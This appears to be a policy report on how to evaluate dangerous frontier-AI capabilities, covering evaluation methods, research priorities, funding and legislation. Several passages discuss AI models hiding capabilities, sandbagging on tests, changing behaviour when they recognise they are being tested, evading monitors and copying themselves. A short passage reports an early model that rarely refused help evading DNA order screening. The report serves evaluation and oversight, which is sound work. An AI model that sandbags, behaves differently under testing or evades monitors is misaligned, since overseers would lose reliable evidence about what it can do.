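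Companies have their own reasons to keep reports short. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with STREAM, a list of the details needed to interpret a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Companies also used different variations of the same virology test, which makes their scores harder to compare. When reports leave out these details, outsiders may have to repeat work that a company has already done. Describing more of the method would be one of the easiest improvements, since the company already has the information.

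Some of the missing detail is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information from its reports, and states whether leaving it out materially affects the conclusions. It also has a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, so that it can check whether a model scores suspiciously well on the others. These precautions make its results more trustworthy. But other researchers can't build on the private tasks, so several teams may spend months creating similar tests.

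A technical solution may protect some secrets without blocking the work. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google can't see an outside evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators, who may not want a company to learn what they know about a threat. This setup protects the evaluator's secrets from the developer, but it doesn't give other scientists a way to check the test.

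Agreeing on common methods also takes time. Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has since changed its name and concentrated on the science of measurement (NAAIMES, 2026). According to AISI, it completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after it began.

### What evaluators can learn within weeks

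Some useful evidence arrives quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that, with the outside filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio finished its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

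Both cases were quick because much of the slow work was already done. OpenAI had a threshold to compare its results with, and SecureBio had a finished test and scores from earlier models. SecureBio was also looking for a problem that a few examples could reveal, and it could check the repair by rerunning the test. Showing that nobody could get past the repaired safeguard would have taken much longer.

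AI systems may speed up some of the slow work. OpenAI already uses auditing agents to search for failures, and AISI uses a model to look for cheating in the records of its tests. Anthropic has gone further since August 2026 with automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that carry out part of the safety research themselves. How much such systems can help depends on the cause of the delay.

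| Cause of delay | What AI systems could speed up | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe to compare with | Searching records of small incidents | The lack of real outcomes |
| Models change during studies | Writing tasks and analysing results | The weeks people need in a laboratory |
| Little access | Running more tests in the same few days | The company's decision about access |
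| High costs and few experts | Routine programming and marking | Computing costs and the need for expert checks |
| Harm during tests | Watching agents for dangerous actions | Containing a model that can evade its monitors |
| Secrecy | Preparing safe versions of reports | Decisions about whom to trust |

Automation can also move the bottleneck. If an evaluator's software can run ten times as many tests, a usage cap becomes a more serious obstacle than a shortage of staff. AI systems are also not yet good at every part of the work, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations. Researchers who rely on a model like GPT-6 Astra, which did worse on tasks that looked like safety research, also need to check that it is performing as well as it can.

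Faster evaluation won't help published results catch up with the newest models if AI speeds up model development just as much. Suppose a trial like Active Site's takes three months of preparation, two months in the laboratory and three months of analysis and review. If AI cuts the preparation and the analysis and review to one month each, the trial takes four months instead of eight. With time horizons doubling every four months, the models would then advance by one doubling before publication instead of two. But if AI also halves the doubling time to two months, they would again advance by two.

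## Which research directions would help most

Even with AI systems doing part of the work, evaluators can't study everything before the next models arrive, so funders have to choose. A research direction is more valuable if it is likely to succeed and its results would come in time to change a decision. It is less valuable if it would also help someone build dangerous capabilities.

A test is worth more when it is more likely to change a decision, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cause $100 million of harm, while the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent all of it. Without a test, the company should add the safeguards, because the expected harm without them is $30 million. With a perfect test, it could add them only if the model is dangerous, which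 lowers the expected cost from $20 million to 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. The test is therefore worth $14 million. If the company were instead 90% sure that the model was dangerous, the same test would be worth only $2 million, because there would be only a 10% chance that it changed the company's decision.

Research to build such a test is worth less than the test itself. If the project has a 40% chance of success, the expected value falls from $14 million to $5.6 million per decision, and the project has no value for decisions that companies make before it ends.

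AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's national institute for AI evaluation also recommends starting from the decision the evaluation will inform. Evaluators with limited resources should first establish who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change the next step. They can then begin with lightweight tests and run more thorough ones if those find something. If nobody has decided how to respond to a bad result, deciding that may be more useful than building the test.

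### What other rankings put first

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals had three priorities. The first was harder tests of capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, which would show what the newest models can do. The second was a better science of evaluation, which would show how far to trust the test scores. The third was better access for outside evaluators, which would let someone other than the developer check the results. Coefficient Giving didn't say which of the three deserved the most money.

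The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced a ranking in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and March 2025, it invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. Only 53 took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. For each area, they scored their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average scores gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

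| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Cyber tests | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
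| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Checking and applying methods that look inside models | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have come third. Sixteen people rated hidden capabilities, so changing one rating would have moved its score by less than 0.3.

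The respondents may also have favoured their own fields, since the institute recruited many of them for having written key papers in the areas on the list. A rating of 5 means only that someone strongly agreed that the reduction in risk would be "significant", so the scores can't show whether one area would prevent ten times as much harm as another. The survey didn't ask whether the research could be misused, but one respondent worried that work on how capabilities emerge could speed up the development of dangerous ones enough to cancel its benefits.

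The broad pattern in the survey's ranking is more reliable than the exact order. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the five areas respondents disagreed about least all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. Respondents rated several kinds of security engineering as very important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes that last for years.

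An international group of researchers has listed its research priorities twice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included seven areas under risk assessment, among them metrology, the science of measurement. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that tests still can't rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for more reliable elicitation, ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and warns that better tests may be critical within several months. If so, funders should strongly prefer research that produces results quickly. Neither version ranks its areas, perhaps because so many contributors could more easily agree to add a topic than to drop one.

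Government institutes have also listed research priorities. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, includes the science of evaluations and research on getting the best performance out of models. AISI also planned simulated company networks for cyber tests, and published results from the first of these within a year. In February 2026, the international network of institutes still hadn't settled what evaluators should prioritise, or whether every evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the measured capability could lead to harm), according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A risk model is necessary for a test that informs a release decision, but not for a benchmark that only tracks progress.

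### Forecasting what the next models will be able to do

If a company could forecast a dangerous capability a year ahead, it could prepare safeguards before it trained the model. Forecasters often rely on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers use more computing power in training. Researchers usually find these laws by training a series of increasingly large models, which is expensive.

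In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this cost by using the scores of about 100 models that other people had already trained. Their method, called observational scaling laws, starts from the fact that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Coefficient Giving summarises the result as three common factors behind the models' capabilities. Each factor rises by a fixed amount whenever training computation is multiplied by ten:

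S = θ × log(C) + ν

Here *S* is a model's level on one factor and *C* is the computation used to train it. The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families of models, because some developers get more capability out of the same computation. The chance *P* of success on a harder task then depends on a weighted sum of the three factors:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Researchers estimate the weights from weaker models and use them to predict how stronger ones will do. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, succeed at a task 1%, 4% and 14% of the time. The odds of success roughly quadruple at each step. If this continues, the next two models will succeed about 40% and 73% of the time. But small errors in the trend add up. If the odds really triple at each step, the second of those models will succeed 60% of the time, and if they grow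 fivefold, 80%.

Some researchers think forecasts like this will miss the most important changes, because they have seen abilities such as multi-step reasoning appear abruptly as models grew. Others argue that these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for a complete solution, gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden rise in the score, as with the ten-step cyberattack described earlier.

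Even if the critics are right about the scoring, the jump still matters, because an attacker also needs the whole attack to work. The dispute affects whether evaluators could have predicted the jump. If the underlying skills improve gradually, evaluators can get early warning by scoring each step or by running many more attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so an ordinary test would probably show no progress. Coefficient Giving therefore preferred tests with fine-grained scores to pass-or-fail tests.

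Developers have made at least one successful forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction of its success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The prediction relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and came close to the actual result. However, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems, and it did well on a reasoning task where earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

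By contrast, AISI's prediction that no 2026 model would solve Zero Energy was immediately proved wrong. OpenAI's prediction was easier to make because it concerned an average score on short, familiar problems, for a model whose training OpenAI controlled. AISI had to predict whether models from several companies would succeed at a long, new task, and most forecasts of dangerous capabilities are more like AISI's.

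Training computation also explains less of a model's performance than it used to, because models now gain a lot from tools, further training and longer runs. Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to extend the method to cover these gains and test it on the next generation of models.

A more modest forecast could be useful sooner. Evaluators could use cheap tests to predict the result of an expensive one, then look closely at any model whose result differs from the prediction. If a model's general scores predict that it will answer 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and it answers only 20% correctly, the test may be faulty or the model may be sandbagging.

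### Warning signs in earlier models

Companies mostly rely on a simpler kind of forecast in their safety frameworks. They assume that a weaker, related capability will appear before the dangerous one and serve as a warning. In their first frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aimed for a "safety buffer" between the two. Barnett and Thiergart describe one case in which this approach works and two in which it fails.

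| Case | What happens | Would more frequent tests help? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough warning | A test finds the warning sign well before the danger arrives | They aren't needed |
| Gap too short | The sign appears first, but the danger arrives before the next test | Yes |
| No warning | The sign and the danger appear together, for example because one improvement causes both | No |

Suppose the warning sign is success at cyber tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and the danger begins at 16 hours. The time horizon has to double twice to get from one to the other, which takes eight months if it doubles every four. A company that tests every six months might find the sign as much as six months after it appears. It would then have only two months left to prepare, and if the safeguards take three months to build, they will be late. If the doubling time fell to two months, the danger could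 arrive before the next test. To be safe, the company needs

time from sign to danger ≥ time between tests + time to prepare safeguards

When there is no warning, the left side is zero and no testing schedule is fast enough. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better way of eliciting capabilities can eliminate the warning, because it may improve the warning sign and the dangerous capability at the same time. The scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% was this type of improvement.

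The 2026 cyber results are closest to the short gap. In April, a model did significantly better than its predecessors on AISI's weakly defended network, and by early September OpenAI had released one that could take over the hardened network. AISI had a warning sign but misjudged how soon the more serious capability would follow.

A missed warning matters more if the model itself might act against its developer, because that could happen during training or internal use. If the danger is misuse, the company can still test the finished model and decide not to release it.

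Tracking many smaller skills is probably safer than relying on one warning sign. AISI breaks a dangerous capability into the skills it requires and tests each of them. It built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet. The results show which skills a model still lacks, so a developer can prepare when only a few remain. This won't help if the model can achieve the same thing using skills that weren't tested.

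### Looking inside a model

Looking inside a model might show whether it lacks a skill or is hiding it. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a probe to find patterns in them. They first record the activations for examples they have labelled, such as honest attempts at a task and deliberately bad ones. They then find the weights that best separate the two groups:

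score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here each *a* is an activation and each *w* is its weight. If the probe also gives high scores to new examples of deliberately bad attempts, the model's activations contain information about whether it is trying. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers can alter the relevant activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

In 2026, Anthropic used such methods to find that Claude Mythos 5.2's choices were affected by recognising that it was being tested in 43% of audit records. Evaluators can use this to decide which results to distrust. But the finding doesn't show that the model believed the other 57% of situations were real, because nobody knows how many cases the method missed.

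To support a claim that a capability is absent, researchers would have to measure how often their method misses one that is present. They can do this with password-locked models, which they train to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Because they hid the skill, they know it is there. By the rule of three, a method would have to find the hidden skill in about 60 such models without a miss for researchers to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. With only 12 models, as in IARPA's test of less reliable triggers, even a perfect score would be compatible with a 22% miss rate.

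A method that scored perfectly on 60 models would still have to work on models as large as the one in question, and on hidden skills that nobody planted. Some dangerous activities may have no distinctive pattern to find, because they combine ordinary skills such as programming and planning.

Further training can provide more direct evidence of whether a model has a hidden skill. Coefficient Giving cites an experiment in which fine-tuning efficiently brought out the hidden skills of password-locked models. A model probably already had a skill if a little training brings it out at full strength, and probably lacked it if the training takes as long as it would for a model that never had the skill. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites research on this kind of test. The company, which publishes open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its fine-tuning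 service. It also wants to know how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort, which would be especially useful to know for open-weight models.

Experts in the 2025 survey gave research on how language models reason internally the highest possible rating for importance, but only 3.5 for tractability. Convincing proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability is probably many years away. Checking whether a model held back on a test is a more realistic goal for the next year or two.

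### Testing a model without handing it over

Developers don't want outsiders to copy their models, and some evaluators don't want developers to see their tests. Casper and Mindermann describe an arrangement that keeps the model's weights hidden from the evaluator and the test hidden from the developer.

One way to achieve this is with a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even its owner can't look into:

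1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single weight.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results, with a signed record of which model and which test it used.

The developer could then prove that a particular version of its model got a certain score on a test the developer had never seen. If the developer later published the fingerprint of the model it released, outsiders could check that it was the version tested. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has built a small demonstration of an evaluation in an enclave. But everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware might be able to steal the model.

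A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that the answers came from the weights with the published fingerprint, without revealing anything else about the weights. The main obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to size, proving one run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours, and an agent runs its model many thousands of times during one task. A third approach, homomorphic encryption, performs the calculations on encrypted data and is also very slow.

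Coefficient Giving thinks that verifiable auditing of the leading models will require significant breakthroughs. Casper and Mindermann are more optimistic about secure testing in general. They consider it known to be possible, and think the remaining work is engineering and deciding how much access each kind of test needs. The two views are compatible because enclaves already exist, but practical proofs for the largest models don't.

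Agents are difficult to audit with either method. When an agent searches the web or uses outside software, its behaviour depends partly on things that the enclave or the proof doesn't cover. A company could also test a model and then release it with different tools or instructions.

A verified score can still be a bad measurement. If the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities poorly, verification would only confirm that the test produced that low score. Good elicitation involves reading the records of failed attempts and trying something else, which is harder in a sealed system. Verifiable auditing is therefore best suited to repeating a finished test on new versions of a model, or to running a government's secret test. Evaluators exploring an unfamiliar model will still need to work with people inside the company.

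### When a hard test becomes a training target

Some people object to funding harder public tests because developers may train their models to pass them. A model might learn the answers without gaining the skill, which could make its scores meaningless. Or it might gain the skill, in which case the test would have helped create the danger it was supposed to detect.

Good tests are also good training material. A developer can let a model attempt a task thousands of times and reinforce whatever raises its score. Coefficient Giving wanted tests that run on widely used software, award partial credit and give the model feedback along the way. These features make a test more informative, but they also make it easier for a model to learn from. Coefficient Giving wanted applicants to address several open problems, including how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets.

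FrontierMath shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer has gained an unfair advantage on a benchmark. When Epoch AI first released it, leading models scored below 2%, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached 25%. Coefficient Giving notes that OpenAI had access to the benchmark. That access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the score.

The objection is more serious for some capabilities than for others. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming and AI research, and they build their own training tasks for both, so one more public test probably changes little. They have no such reason to teach a model to make weapons, but someone with an open-weight model might use a public set of questions and answers to do so. Evaluators should therefore keep tasks about biological and chemical weapons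 secret, even if that makes the results harder to check.

Evaluators can also use private tasks like SecureBio's to find out whether a model saw the public ones in training. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 public tasks and 65% on 200 private ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the 15-point gap is probably real. Either the model has seen the public tasks or the private ones are harder. Evaluators can check whether the private tasks are harder by giving both sets to models released before the test.

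Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute suggests that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and details that could help people get past safeguards. A second team with security clearance could then check the answer key. Evaluators also have to keep private tasks from leaking during the test, since a developer that hosts the model may be able to read every prompt. Secure enclaves would solve this problem even if nobody used them for a formal audit.

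### Comparing the directions

Unlike the lists of priorities, the table compares these directions with slower or less technical work, such as trials with human participants. Its times are rough judgements, not published estimates, and assume the money is available now.

| Research direction | Question it could answer | Time to a usable result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better threat models | Which capabilities would add most to the danger? | 3 to 9 months | Secret information and few experts |
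| Elicitation standards | How hard did the evaluators try, and are two results comparable? | 6 to 12 months | Getting companies to follow them |
| Harder tests | Can a model do the step that stops attackers today? | 6 to 12 months | Models quickly reach full marks |
| Pooled uplift trials | How much does AI help people? | 9 to 15 months | Skilled staff, and models that change during the trial |
| Incident data | Do test results match what happens in real use? | Months for cyberattacks, perhaps never for biological ones | Companies' reluctance to share |
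| Capability forecasting | When might a dangerous capability arrive? | 1 to 2 years | New methods that break old trends |
| Inspection of model internals | Is a model hiding something? | 1 to 2 years for checking tests, much longer for proving absence | Nobody knows what the methods miss |
| Verifiable auditing | Did this model really get this score? | 1 to 2 years with enclaves, much longer with proofs | Computing costs and agents that use outside tools |

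Better threat models are probably the best use of additional funding. They are cheap to develop, don't require access to a new AI model, and affect the value of all the other work, as the water-company example showed. Researchers can also borrow existing methods. For example, AISI uses fault trees, a technique from nuclear safety and aviation that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some of the results will have to stay secret.

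Elicitation standards would come next, because they would improve almost every test at little cost. According to AISI, the international network's first guidance covers how to refine elicitation and keep results comparable. Casper and Mindermann want reports to describe the version of the system, its environment, the elicitation and the criteria for success. Research into stronger elicitation methods is also valuable, but attackers could use them too. A standard for reporting how much effort evaluators put into elicitation carries much less of this risk.

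The next priority depends on the danger. For biological weapons, it should be pooled uplift trials, because no other direction directly measures how much AI helps people. Six trials the size of Active Site's, run at the same time with the same tasks and models, would together have enough participants to detect a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10%. At $1.9 million each, they would cost about $11 million, slightly more than the entire hypothetical budget in the 2025 expert survey, but the results would directly inform decisions about whether to release models without biological safeguards.

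For cyberattacks, harder tests and incident data are more urgent. A test like Zero Energy can show within days that a new model has crossed a threshold, and incident data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Would-be attackers are less likely to describe their experiences in public, so AI companies and the organisations that were attacked hold most of the useful records.

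Forecasting, inspection of model internals and verifiable auditing will help less with decisions in 2027 than the quicker directions will, but they still deserve steady funding because the quicker directions can't replace them. If models get better at recognising tests, even an excellent behavioural test may no longer reveal what they can do. Research on model internals will take too long if it starts only after that happens.

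## What research funding and policy measures have delivered so far

Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for some of this research. Governments have also begun to ask or require companies to disclose what they know about their models. Most of these efforts are less than three years old, so it is easier to list what they have produced than to judge how much difference they have made.

### How much money there is

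The UK's AI Security Institute appears to have the largest public budget for testing advanced models. DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for the institute, lists £66 million for the year to March 2026 and plans for £60 million in each of the next four years. The institute was therefore due to get 9% less per year than in 2025–26, before inflation, while its tests were getting harder to build. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, puts the budget at about £66 million a year and says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, but the £240 million is the planned total for the four years after March 2026.

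In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed the sum and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. A further £165 million will go to biosecurity, mainly to detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures rather than to test what AI models can do.

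The US spends much less than the UK. A 2026 budget agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, allows "up to $10,000,000" for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute's planned £60 million is almost eight times as much, at $1.30 to the pound. For 2027, CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, whose main expertise is measurement, by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

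Some members of Congress want to give CAISI far more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. House Republicans also hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that this bill proposes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the government is running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December, so all the sums for 2027 are still proposals.

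CAISI may also have problems that money won't solve. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments and has no permanent head. (CAISSI is its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) It says one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than an official statement. If the report is right, a larger budget might pay for more tests without giving the public any more results.

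The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with either institute. It belongs to the European Commission and enforces the AI Act, so testing models is only part of its job.

Grants for individual projects are mostly small. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund at the UK institute that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects if each receives the maximum. Thinking Machines limits its grants to $50,000 in credits. These amounts suit a few researchers with a well-defined question, but Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about seven times the largest Challenge Fund grant. CAISI's whole budget for 2026 would have paid for five such trials.

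Companies also support public research by letting researchers use their models for free. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the government is putting in. Credits are useful for work that needs a lot of computing, but they can't pay biologists' salaries. They also make a public laboratory dependent on the companies, though this matters less for a laboratory that tracks diseases than it would for one that tests its donors' models.

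### What one round of grants produced

In November 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on realistic tasks. Two of the benchmarks it funded were LAB-Bench and Cybench. LAB-Bench tests biology research skills, such as designing protocols and interpreting tables and figures, and Cybench is a set of hacking challenges. The UK and US AI safety institutes used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Governments were therefore using the benchmarks only about a year after the call for proposals.

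The tests also became outdated quickly. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving was asking for harder ones because some existing benchmarks were "already saturated, or close to saturation". The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the first models the institutes tested on LAB-Bench, had matched or beaten people in two of five categories.

Cybench had a different weakness. Coefficient Giving considered it a precursor test for catastrophic cyber capabilities, because it didn't directly test whether a model could find the most valuable unknown flaws. A precursor test is most useful while models fail it, since a model that can't solve a practice challenge is unlikely to break into a hardened network. Once models pass, evaluators need another test to find out how much more the models can do.

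The lessons from this first round have stayed useful longer than the scores. In its next call, Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that would take leading experts days or more, and tests in which a high score would be strong evidence of danger. It also encouraged applicants to build on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, so that other evaluators could easily run their tests. The old benchmarks can still show when weaker models, including open-weight ones, reach the level Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached in 2024.

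It is less clear whether the grants changed any decisions. The account comes from the funder, and government use of a benchmark doesn't show that its results affected a release. The institutes might also have found other tests if these had not existed. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that an evaluation can change a decision, because it led OpenAI to replace an early version of the model.

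### What the laws and agreements require

| Measure | Date | What it requires or offers | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state | The state can now fine companies for breaking their own frameworks |
| US executive order on AI security | 2 June 2026 | Agencies must set up a scheme for developers to give the government early access voluntarily | Unclear |
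| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines | The Commission has hired outside experts, but it is too early to judge its enforcement |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Unclear, and no law enforces it |
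| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | None yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Large developers must commission independent audits | None yet |

The EU has the strongest powers on this list. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

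California's law relies more on what companies have promised. Each company decides what goes into its framework, within broad requirements, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it can also reward cautious wording, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework. The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

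New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois audits will start a year later.

The federal measures are less demanding. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the June order lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order also rules out using the scheme as a compulsory licence. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is just enough to meet the AEF-1 standard and about five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, but a developer could also offer only a week or no access at all.

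Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An external auditor could make a company's claims more credible, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish. According to HeadTopics, the administration hasn't specified how it will monitor whether companies keep such voluntary promises.

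### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new AI law would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. The president could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

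Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter regulation, expects the veto to prevent a strong standalone law for now. He sees better chances for popular measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. He also suggests adding money for CAISI to bills the president can't easily veto, such as those that fund the government. Because he is an advocate, his list may partly reflect his hopes, but his reasoning about the votes is sound.

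Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Both measures would directly affect how much evaluators can learn. The bill would override state laws only where they are less strict. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

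The other proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to check for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30 days. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

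The bill also allows release if the government misses its deadline, as MeriTalk notes. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency without enough evaluators could allow a dangerous model to be released by default. Even 60 days would be too short to design a new test like AISI's Zero Energy, which took five months. The agency would need finished tests before it received the model, so the review would depend on research that had already been funded.

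Neither proposal will become law quickly. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass before 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Committee leaders are also competing for control of the subject. According to Lau and colleagues, some have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more in the same elections.

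Congress can hold hearings without the president's consent, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Wiblin wants members to ask companies which models they are training now and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Answers under oath could reveal results that no outside evaluator has had permission to see, but they would be less systematic than an evaluation because they depend on members knowing what to ask.

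### How policy produces knowledge

A research grant can pay for a good test, but it can't make a company supply the model. The European Commission now has the power to do that, at least for models sold in the EU. This could help with the access problem that left SecureBio with four days for testing, although officials still have to use the power and have people qualified to run the tests.

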